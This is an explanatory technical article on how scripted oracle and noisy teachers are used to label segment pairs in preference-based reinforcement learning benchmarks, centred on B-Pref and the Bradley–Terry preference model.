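# Scripted teachers in preference-based reinforcement learning benchmarks

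## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what a scripted teacher is

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an artificial agent from comparisons instead of a hand-written scoring rule. A teacher looks at two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The method uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and then trains the agent to maximize the estimated reward. The teacher is in principle a person, but in most published experiments it is a short program with direct access to the reward function that the method is meant to recover.

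In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, often a physics simulator or a video game. At each time step, it receives a state, which describes the situation (joint angles and speeds for a simulated robot, screen images for an Atari game), and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight.

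For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. Measuring the reward can also require extra sensors. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. Learning the reward from comparisons between clips of behaviour avoids both problems, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

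### The training loop

The clips, called segments, are sequences of states and actions without rewards, and the two segments in a pair normally have the same length. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, a segment lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds of play. In their robot experiments, it lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. They had also tried single frames and found them much less informative per comparison. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

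Training then repeats five steps.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm stores what happens. An untrained agent moves at random, which gives a teacher little to judge, so Lee and colleagues first let the agent explore without any task, rewarding it only for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The algorithm draws pairs of segments from the store. It can do so at random. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, though on some tasks this made the results worse.
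3. The teacher labels each pair: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. A human teacher may also answer that the two cannot be compared, and the algorithm then drops the pair.
4. The algorithm fits a neural network, the reward model, to the labels collected so far. The network takes in a state, usually with the action, and puts out a number.
5. The agent trains on those numbers as though the environment had supplied them, and the loop returns to step 1.

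Collecting labels throughout training matters because new labels correct the reward model's errors as they appear. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Even with repeated collection, the labels cover less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment.

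### From labels to a reward function

Step 4 has a gap in it. The reward model produces one number per time step, while the label concerns a whole pair of segments. A preference model closes the gap: it is a formula that gives the probability that a teacher prefers one segment to another. The usual choice starts from the partial return, the sum of the rewards within one segment. Write R(A) and R(B) for the partial returns of segments A and B, computed with the reward model's current numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, then gives

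P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))].

Suppose A has a partial return of 12 and B has 10. The difference is 2, and the probability that the teacher prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Partial returns of 102 and 100 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

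To fit the reward model, the algorithm compares these probabilities with the labels and minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one pair this is

loss = −[ y(A) log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) log P(B preferred to A) ],

where the label y is (1, 0) if the teacher chose A, (0, 1) if the teacher chose B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The algorithm adds up the loss over all the pairs. In the example, a label in favour of A costs 0.13 and a label in favour of B costs 2.13. The corrections differ accordingly. A label for A widens the gap between the two partial returns a little, whereas a label for B narrows it with about seven times the force. Since a partial return is a plain sum, each correction falls equally on every step of the segment, and the network can find out which steps deserved it only by fitting many different segments at once.

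The formula assumes that people's preferences depend only on the rewards inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observed that nearly all recent work made this partial-return assumption. They proposed replacing partial return with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) still attributes the partial-return assumption to most existing work.

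### The oracle teacher

An oracle teacher replaces the person in step 3 with a program that compares sums of reward. The experimenter takes a benchmark task that comes with its own reward function, the true reward, and hides that function from the learner. When the algorithm submits a pair of segments, the program adds up the true reward in each and picks the segment with the higher total, called the partial return. If the partial returns are 12 and 10, it picks the first segment every time, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the second would be preferred about one time in eight. It would also pick the first every time if the returns were 10.01 and 10. If the returns are equal, as often happens in Atari games when neither segment contains any scoring, the oracle of Christiano and colleagues reports a tie.

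"Scripted teacher" is the wider term, covering any program that labels pairs from the true reward, including programs that err on purpose. *PREDILECT* (2024), for instance, describes an oracle with a 10% error rate, meant to mimic human mistakes. Other papers call these programs synthetic labellers or simulated teachers.

Human labels are affordable for a single experiment but become expensive when experiments are repeated. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used up to 6,800 labels per training run and estimated a rate of 750 labels an hour, so one run takes about nine hours of labelling. Testing a single version of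 the algorithm on their nine games, with three runs of each, would take about 245 hours, and a paper usually compares several versions. Human labels are also delayed. In the same experiments, they arrived about every six hours, while the program labelled its pairs immediately.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also cites the difficulty of designing an interface and the unreliability of the answers, and suggests that such difficulties may explain why so many studies simulate the feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give reproducibility as a reason, because another laboratory can run the same program but can't count on getting the same answers from human contractors.

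The last reason concerns measurement. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with several scripted teachers, that nobody can look up a person's reward function. Nobody can therefore compute exactly how well an agent has served that person. With a scripted teacher, the experimenter can score the agent on the true reward at the end. A low score is then easier to diagnose. Ibarz and colleagues reason that with synthetic labels it has only two possible causes: the reward model did not fit the labels, or the agent did not maximise the reward model. Human labels add two more possibilities, that people labelled carelessly or that they wanted something other than the game's score.

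These advantages have made the oracle teacher the standard choice. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) describe it as the most widely used labeller in the field. It is still in use, and the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only this teacher. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), however, includes results with scripted teachers "for reference purposes" and calls the setting less realistic than one with human teachers.

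### The first comparison with people

In deep reinforcement learning, simulated feedback goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who were mainly interested in human feedback. The idea is older, and they cite 2012 work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who drew labels from their own statistical model. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on each of eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games in three ways: with labels from human judges, with labels from what they called a synthetic oracle, and with the true reward.

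On the robotics tasks, a human label was typically worth between half a synthetic label and a whole one. The exception was Ant, a four-legged walking robot, where human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones. The paper attributes this to the fact that the contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk. The true reward contained a similar bonus, but it helped less.

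On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, or the uneven pace of labelling, which could concentrate the labels in a few kinds of situation. On Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing, whereas the agent trained with synthetic labels eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on the driving game Enduro. An agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so the true reward gives it little guidance at first, but the contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing.

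The evidence is thinner than the range of tasks suggests. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average five runs on the robots and three on the games, so small differences between them are weak evidence. On two of the robotics tasks, the human judge was one of the authors. The experimenters also made the two kinds of teacher more alike before comparing them. They removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' true reward because a person watching a video cannot see torque. They gave the contractors a guide to good behaviour in each task (the Cheetah robot "should move to the right as fast as possible") and told them to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. A contractor who follows these instructions is estimating by eye roughly what the oracle calculates by adding up the reward. The close match between people and the oracle is therefore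 evidence about instructed labellers, but much weaker evidence about people who bring their own idea of what the agent should do.

Later papers disagree about the 10% error rate in the 2017 study. In the original paper, the oracle's preferences "exactly reflect" the true reward, and the learner assumes that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the assumed rate of wrong labels is 5%. Ibarz and colleagues, who adopted the same assumption, replace the Bradley–Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This lowers the 0.88 of the earlier example to 0.84 and keeps the prediction from exceeding 0.95, however large the difference in partial return. Metz and colleagues instead write that the 2017 study simulated human error by switching labels with a fixed probability of 10%.

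Christiano and colleagues introduced the correction because people sometimes make errors even when one clip is obviously better. The learner's formula also allowed for such errors in the synthetic runs, but the oracle teacher never made any, so those runs are not evidence that the method tolerates wrong labels.

Ibarz and colleagues, in a direct follow-up to the 2017 study, did test wrong labels, and their results separate two ways in which people differ from the oracle. Most of their experiments used synthetic labels. When they used labels from hired contractors instead, the human labels outperformed synthetic ones only in Beamrider, did about as well in most games, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. Adding mistakes to the synthetic labels at similar rates barely hurt performance in most games, but did hurt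 it in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so carelessness cannot explain the results. The agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not punish, and the agent became passive. Adding random errors to an oracle teacher can simulate a tired contractor's mistakes, but not a preference for something the true reward leaves out.

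Metcalf and colleagues state that researchers who develop and compare algorithms on synthetic labels need to know whether success there carries over to practice. The labels come from a program that adds up the true reward, so it is unclear how much an algorithm's success with them shows about how well it will learn from people.

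## The B-Pref benchmark and its six teachers

B-Pref is a benchmark whose scripted teacher can be set to make errors. Lee and colleagues released it in 2021, when preference-based reinforcement learning had no standard test and results were hard to compare across papers. They ruled out human labellers because a benchmark has to produce results quickly. They also thought the oracle teacher was unrealistic, since people give noisy answers, forget the start of a clip and press the wrong button. They instead used a single program, SimTeacher, with five settings that each add one kind of imperfection to the oracle teacher. Experimenters can switch each setting on or off.

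### How SimTeacher labels a pair

SimTeacher receives two segments, A and B, and works through four steps in order.

1. **Skip test.** The program adds up the true reward in each segment. If both partial returns fall below a skip threshold, it discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
2. **Equality test.** If the two partial returns differ by less than an equality threshold, the program reports a tie, (0.5, 0.5).
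3. **Sampled preference.** Otherwise it calculates the probability that A is better and draws a preference at random with that probability.
4. **Accidental flip.** With probability ε, it reverses the preference it has just drawn.

A flip can only affect pairs that reach step 3, so a tie always stays a tie. The probability in step 3 is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β S(A)) / [exp(β S(A)) + exp(β S(B))],

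where S is a weighted sum of the true rewards in a segment of H steps:

S = γ^(H−1) r(1) + γ^(H−2) r(2) + … + γ r(H−1) + r(H).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with two additions, β and γ. The rationality constant, β, controls how reliably the program picks the segment with the higher sum. Suppose the first segment's sum is 12 and the second's is 10. The program picks the first segment 50% of the time with β = 0, 55% with β = 0.1, and 88% with β = 1. As β grows without limit, the program becomes an oracle teacher. Since β multiplies the rewards, its effect depends on their size. If a task's rewards were ten times larger, a teacher with β = 1 would behave as though β were 10.

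The second addition, γ, is a discount factor that gives less weight to earlier steps in a segment. Lee and colleagues include it because a person may remember the end of a segment best. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and the first step carries less than 0.1%. For example, a robot might walk well for 40 steps in one segment, earning 1 at each, and then fall and earn nothing for the last ten. In another, it might lie on the ground for 40 steps, earning nothing, and then walk well for ten. The partial returns are 40 and 10, so an oracle teacher picks the first segment. The weighted sums are 3.4 and 6.5, so a teacher with γ = 0.9 and a very large β picks the second. The discount applies only in step 3, and the skip and equality tests use plain sums.

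### The six settings

B-Pref tests a method with six versions of SimTeacher. The first is the oracle teacher, and each of the others changes one setting.

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Skip threshold | Equality threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | → ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | → ∞ | 1 | 0 | adaptive | 0 |
| Equal | → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | adaptive |
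| Myopic | → ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main text of the B-Pref paper gives ε = 0.1 for the Mistake teacher, but the appendix gives ε = 0. The appendix value must be a misprint, since it would make Mistake identical to Oracle, and the two teachers gave different results.

Stoc (short for "stochastic") and Mistake both produce some wrong labels. Stoc errs mainly when the segments' partial returns are close. It picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. Mistake has a 10% chance of erring on any pair, even one in which one robot walks and the other lies on its back.

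B-Pref's Oracle never reports a tie because its equality threshold is 0, whereas the oracle of Christiano and colleagues reported one when the returns were equal.

The thresholds for Skip and Equal could not be fixed numbers, because reward scales differ from task to task. Lee and colleagues therefore made them depend on how well the agent is doing:

threshold = (segment length / episode length) × (agent's current average return) × 0.1.

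The average return is the average true reward that the agent currently earns in an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. If segments last 50 steps, episodes last 1,000 steps and the average return is 600, a typical segment earns 600 × 50 / 1,000 = 30. The threshold is a tenth of that, or 3. Skip discards a pair if both segments earn less than 3. Equal reports a tie if the segments' total rewards differ by less than 3, so it treats 31 and 29 as equal, but not 32 and 28.

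The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the same two clips can get different answers at different points in training. At an average return of 300, the threshold would be 1.5, and Equal would have stated a preference between the clips scoring 31 and 29.

In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as leaving out pairs with similar behaviour, but their algorithm leaves out pairs in which both segments are poor. It would keep two excellent segments even if they were nearly identical.

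### Tasks and label budgets

The benchmark has four tasks. Two come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with joints and motors. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to walk, and in Quadruped, a four-legged robot does. The other two come from Meta-world, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In Button Press, the arm pushes a button, and in Sweep Into, it sweeps an object into a hole.

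All four tasks have dense rewards, which give partial credit at nearly every step, whereas sparse rewards arrive only on success. The agents receive readings such as joint positions instead of camera images. Lee and colleagues made these choices to keep other problems out of the comparison. An agent that sees images must first learn to interpret them, and an agent with sparse rewards must first find a reward. Dense rewards also help the scripted teacher, because two segments almost never have the same partial return. It can therefore rank nearly every pair, including pairs in which neither robot comes close to the goal. With sparse rewards, both segments in most early comparisons would have a return of 0.

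Segments last 50 steps on the walking tasks and 25 on the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues gave their main method 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels in total over ten sessions on the walking tasks, and 10,000 or 20,000 over 200 sessions on the arm tasks. Ibarz and colleagues estimated a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which a person would need about 27 hours to supply 20,000 labels for one training run.

The score is normalised return on the walking tasks and success rate on the arm tasks. For each combination, Lee and colleagues report the interquartile mean of the ten runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters so that one lucky or failed run cannot decide the result.

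### PEBBLE and PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues tested two methods. One, PrefPPO, updates the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a more recent training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from behaviour the current policy has just produced, then discards it. This suits a reward model that keeps changing, because no outdated rewards remain in use, but the agent needs a lot of new experience.

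PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past behaviour and learns from it repeatedly. Each time the reward model changes, the rewards stored with that behaviour become wrong. PEBBLE solves this by recalculating every stored reward after each update. Its reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which the agent earns in the exploration phase before the first labels arrive, is

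r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among stored states).

In the earlier paper that introduced PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues tested it with an oracle teacher. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with at least as many labels. On Quadruped, recalculating PEBBLE's stored rewards improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further.

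That paper also contains a small experiment with people. A Walker agent trained on the suite's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. One author then acted as the teacher and used 200 labels to train a Walker that used both legs. Normalised return cannot measure this improvement, because the one-legged gait already earns the maximum score. A person who consistently preferred two-legged walking would sometimes contradict the true reward, and those labels would be errors by B-Pref's standard.

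For the benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase, and both methods chose their pairs by disagreement between several reward models. The comparison is therefore mainly between PPO and SAC with its recalculated rewards. The researchers tuned each method separately for every task, which is easier in a benchmark than in practice, where there is no true reward to tune against.

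### What happened with each teacher

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments, by especially large margins on the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly well from Oracle, Equal and Skip, whose definite preferences are always correct. They often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues put Myopic in neither group when they discuss the results.

The damage done by Mistake is surprising because wrong labels at similar rates barely hurt performance in most games in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. The smaller budgets on the walking tasks may be part of the reason, since 500 labels include few correct ones to offset each wrong one. But the arm tasks had larger budgets than Atari, so small budgets cannot explain the poor results there. The two studies also differ in their training algorithms and in how the learner allows for errors, so the comparison does not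 show how much harm a 10% error rate does in general.

Lee and colleagues tried one remedy, label smoothing, which replaces each label y with 0.9y + 0.05. A label of (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05), so the reward model is trained to assign the teacher's choice a probability of 0.95 instead of 1. They tested it with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 labels from the Mistake teacher and five runs, and found only marginal gains.

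B-Pref presents label smoothing as the approach of the two Atari papers, but Ibarz and colleagues applied the formula to the predicted probability P and left the label alone. The difference is large when a label is wrong. Suppose the reward model correctly gives A a 99% chance of being preferred, and the teacher reports B by mistake. The loss then pushes the two partial returns towards each other. If the strongest possible push is 1, the push is 0.99 with no correction, 0.94 with label smoothing and 0.15 with the adjusted prediction. The last is much smaller because the adjusted prediction already allows for occasional wrong answers. The failure of label smoothing on Walker is therefore weak evidence against the correction used in the Atari experiments.

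B-Pref also tests how to choose pairs and when to ask for labels. On Quadruped, choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs for variety worked no better than random and took longer. In most environments, asking for more labels early or late in training brought no large gain over an even schedule.

### Why an "equal" answer can help

On Quadruped, agents trained with either Equal or Skip performed better than those trained with Oracle, even though Oracle's answers are always correct and Equal gives no preference between some segments that differ.

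The loss function offers an explanation. When the label is a tie, the loss for the pair is

loss = −½ log P(A preferred to B) − ½ log P(B preferred to A).

The loss for a tie is smallest when both probabilities are one half, which happens when the reward model gives the two segments the same partial return. If the model gives them 12 and 10, the loss is 1.13, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 as the returns come together. A tie is therefore evidence that the two segments are worth about the same. This is useful if, say, the robot in one segment walks with a slightly different gait and the reward model has wrongly attached a large value to the difference.

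When Oracle compares segments A and B, whose true partial returns are 30.1 and 30, it prefers A. The loss is then −log P(A preferred to B), which keeps falling as the predicted difference grows past the true difference of 0.1. It is 0.64 at 0.1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The label is correct, but it pushes the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference, and only the labels on other pairs limit this. Skip may help in a similar way, by removing pairs in which both robots failed and one happened to fail by slightly less.

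This probably matters more because of how these methods choose pairs. Pairs on which the reward models disagree often include close calls, which Equal marks as ties. When Lee and colleagues counted the ties on Quadruped with a budget of 2,000 questions, choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than the other selection methods but still led to higher returns. They expect that the uncertain pairs were more informative. The count is consistent with that, but it cannot separate the value of a tie label from the value of a well-chosen pair. The comparison between Equal and Oracle comes closer to isolating the effect of the tie label, although the advantage they report is for a hard task such as Quadruped and may not hold elsewhere.

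### The authors' reasons and limits

Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see the effect of each. They accept that perhaps no single teacher matches real human behaviour, and point out that other researchers can combine the settings. The learner had no information about which kind of error to expect and always used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Lee and colleagues suggest that estimating the teacher's errors might improve the results.

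B-Pref lists learning from images, sparse rewards, and whether a learned reward function still works when the environment changes among the properties it did not explore. Its experiments contain no human labels, so they don't show how closely the settings match real people. An error rate of 10% is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed among their contractors, but the values of β and γ have no such support. Even the imperfect teachers judge a segment by summing its true reward, as the learner assumes.

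### Which teachers later papers use

The oracle teacher remained the usual choice after B-Pref, and Metcalf and colleagues used it in their comparison with human labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) generate labels from the true reward, which they call common practice, and add no errors to them.

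Fewer papers use the noisy teachers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses Mistake with different error rates. Two papers from the summer of 2026 use all five imperfections. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies one of them to each label, while *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applies all of them to every pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces new teachers whose errors depend on features of the clips.

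| Paper | Year | Scripted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | 2021 | Oracle |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 2021 | Oracle and five noisy teachers, one at a time |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 2024 | Oracle, beside human labels |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2024 | Mistake, with varying error rates |
| *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* | 2026 | Errors that depend on features of the clips |
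| Luu and colleagues | 2026 | Oracle, with human labels for one dataset |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | Oracle, and one of five imperfections drawn for each label |
| Kim and Choi | 2026 | Oracle, and all five imperfections at once |

Luu and colleagues made an exception for one dataset of a hopping robot. They used labels that people had given for an earlier paper, because scripted labels did not work there with any of the methods they compared, even in large quantities. Labels that agree perfectly with the true reward are evidently not always useful for training.

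The two papers that use all five imperfections are about robots that serve many users with different tastes. Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users, who each weigh three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy use, differently. A user labels a single 50-step clip as good if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5, and as bad otherwise. In the noisy conditions, the program draws one of the five imperfections at random for each label. Kim and colleagues' method largely kept its advantage over the alternatives at both noise levels, which altered 16% and 28% of the labels.

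B-Pref's teachers compare pairs of clips, so Kim and colleagues had to adapt them to label single clips, and some now behave differently. Skip removes labels at random, with a probability of 10% or 25%, regardless of whether the clip is poor. Stoc changed even more. At the lower noise level, Kim and colleagues kept B-Pref's β = 1 but applied it to the distance between the clip's score and 0.5. That distance is never more than 0.5, so even a perfect clip has only a 62% chance of being called good. On B-Pref's walking tasks, where a single step can earn up to 1, the same β would make the teacher practically certain to prefer a perfect 50-step segment to one that earned nothing. Two papers can therefore both report B-Pref noise with β = 1 even though the labels are almost random in one and almost perfect in the other.

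Kim and Choi kept pairwise comparisons, with segments of 25 steps. Their simulated users prefer a robot to move at a certain speed, and in some tasks also to keep to a certain height or energy use. The program first weights the rewards with γ = 0.9, then applies the skip test and the equality test, draws a preference with β = 12, and flips it with probability 0.1. Unlike SimTeacher, it uses the weighted sums in the two tests as well as in drawing the preference, and its thresholds do not rise as the agent improves. They are fixed for each user at a tenth of the average return of the segments in the dataset.

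The noise had a mixed effect on how satisfied users were with the resulting robots, which Kim and Choi measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the task where 12 users cared only about the speed of a HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, average satisfaction with Kim and Choi's method fell from 0.51 with the oracle teacher to 0.39 with the noisy one. With 100 users it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. Each figure averages only three runs. Kim and Choi also trained every reward model until it agreed with the oracle's labels on at least 90% of pairs that it had not seen in training. This would have softened the effect of noise, because a seriously distorted reward model would not have met the condition. With real users, there would be no oracle labels for this check.

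## What the teacher and the learner have in common

SimTeacher adds up the true reward in each of two segments and turns the difference between the totals into a label. The learner searches for the hidden reward that best explains the labels, on the assumption that they were produced in this way. The teacher and the learner therefore use nearly the same formula, one to produce labels and the other to interpret them. If people compare segments differently, a test with SimTeacher will not show it.

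### The segment score and the labelling rule

A preference model has two parts. The segment score gives each clip a number, and the labelling rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the teacher prefers one clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, wrote a general form that keeps the parts separate:

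P(A preferred to B) = logistic[G(A) − G(B)], where G = g(1) + g(2) + … + g(H).

Here g(t) is whatever step t contributes to the score, and logistic(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−x)]. If g is the reward, G is the partial return and the formula is the usual Bradley–Terry model. The same labelling rule applies when g is the negated regret of each step, which makes G the negated regret of the segment.

The assumed score can be wrong when the assumed rule for choosing is right, and vice versa. A tired person who judges clips by partial return but sometimes presses the wrong button uses the assumed score and a different rule. A person who marks down every clip in which the robot is about to fall may follow the assumed rule exactly, but with a different score. Collecting more labels helps with the tired person's mistakes because they are random, but not with a different score, because each new label repeats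 the same discrepancy.

### Where each teacher departs from the learner

In B-Pref, the learner makes the same assumption whichever teacher supplies the labels: plain partial returns and a logistic rule with β = 1.

| Teacher | Segment score | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Learner's assumption* | Partial return | Logistic, β = 1 |
| Stoc | Partial return | Logistic, β = 1 |
| Oracle | Partial return | Always the higher score |
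| Mistake | Partial return | The higher score 90% of the time, whatever the gap |
| Skip | Partial return | As Oracle, but no label if both scores are low |
| Equal | Partial return | As Oracle, but a tie if the scores are close |
| Myopic | Weighted sum of the same rewards | As Oracle |

**Stoc**, which B-Pref presents as one of the imperfect teachers, matches the learner in both parts, so misspecification cannot explain why both methods often did poorly with it. They did poorly because the labels were noisy and there were too few of them to average the noise out.

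**Oracle** is the limit of Stoc as β grows. No finite reward function fits its labels best, because the learner can always reduce the loss by multiplying every reward by a larger number. B-Pref prevents this by limiting each step's learned reward to between −1 and 1. The learned rewards therefore have a different scale from the true ones, although Lee and colleagues found them reasonably well aligned. The difference in scale matters little, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

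A more serious limitation is that Oracle's labels show which of two segments is better but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that noisy labels can contain more information than perfect ones. If a Bradley–Terry teacher labels every possible pair of segments, including segments of different lengths, infinitely many times, its labels determine the reward of every step that can occur, because how often it picks the worse segment reveals how far apart the two are. Oracle is noiseless and never picks the worse segment, so its labels lack this information.

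An example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper shows how this can lead to the wrong policy. An agent chooses between a safe action, which earns 0, and a gamble, which earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if the prize is 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. In both cases, an oracle teacher ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, so any number of its labels would fit both reward functions perfectly.

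Stoc's labels would eventually separate the two cases, but very slowly. Stoc picks the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. B-Pref's largest budget is 20,000 labels in total. The theoretical advantage of noisy labels is therefore consistent with Stoc's poor results in practice.

**Mistake** has the right score and a rule that the learner misreads. Suppose it labels one pair many times and prefers the better segment in 90% of cases. If the learner predicts the better segment with probability p, its average loss is

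−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.9. Under the logistic rule, that probability corresponds to a difference in partial return of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The best fit is 2.2 whether the true difference is 0.1 or 40, because the learner treats frequent errors as a sign that two segments are close.

No reward function can give every pair a difference of 2.2. If A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, then A must beat C by 4.4. With equally many labels for each of the three pairs, the best fit puts A about 1.6 above B, B about 1.6 above C, and A about 3.3 above C. The order is still right, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the error rate and the other pairs in the comparison, not on the true rewards.

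Skip differs from Oracle only in discarding some pairs, and Equal differs only in calling some pairs ties. Equal's ties contain some of the information about distance that Oracle's labels lack, which may be part of why agents trained with Equal did better on Quadruped.

Myopic is the only teacher with a different score, and the difference is modest. With γ = 0.9, the weights in a 50-step segment add up to (1 − 0.9^50) / 0.1, or 9.95. The last ten steps contribute (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1, or 6.51, which is 65% of the total, as given earlier. In the 25-step segments of the robot-arm tasks, the last ten steps make up 70%.

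Myopic adds up the same true rewards as the other teachers, however strong its weighting, so its labels do not reflect anything the true reward leaves out. The learner may also be able to average out much of the distortion from the weighting. If the algorithm cuts clips at random points, a given movement falls near the end of a clip about as often as near the beginning, so Myopic overweights it in some labels and underweights it in others. The error does not average out like this when a person cares about something outside the true reward.

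The name "Myopic" can mislead, because B-Pref's Myopic teacher gives the least weight to the earliest part of a clip, while short-sightedness in reinforcement learning usually means giving too little weight to later rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated the usual kind. In one of their examples, a person moving through a grid plans at most four steps ahead, and so goes to a nearby reward without considering a better one further away. A learner that assumes nearly optimal planning infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. No B-Pref teacher can produce this error, because they all compare clips only by what happens within them.

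### The same β can mean different amounts of noise

Because β multiplies the rewards, setting it to 1 does not fix how often a teacher errs.

Suppose two walking robots earn average rewards of 0.62 and 0.60 per step. Over 50 steps, their partial returns differ by 1, and Stoc prefers the worse segment 27% of the time. If the benchmark's designers had made the reward scale ten times larger, the difference would be 10 and Stoc would err about once in 22,000 comparisons. Shortening the segments to 25 steps on the original scale reduces the difference to 0.5 and raises the error rate to 38%.

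Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds of Skip and Equal to each task's reward scale but left β at 1 for every task. If a method does well with Stoc on one task and badly on another, the second task may be harder, or its labels may be noisier. It would be fairer to choose β separately for each task so that the teacher makes the same proportion of errors on a fixed set of pairs.

For the learner, a wrong β is almost harmless. If the teacher uses β = 10 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner recovers rewards that are ten times too large, but the same policy is still best. In this sense, a Bradley–Terry teacher with any finite β matches the learner, provided that the score is right.

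### Teacher models against learner models

The possible tests form a grid, with a row for each model that could produce the labels and a column for each model that the learner could assume.

| Labels produced by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Matched | Wrong score |
| Regret | Wrong score | Matched |
| People | Unknown | Unknown |

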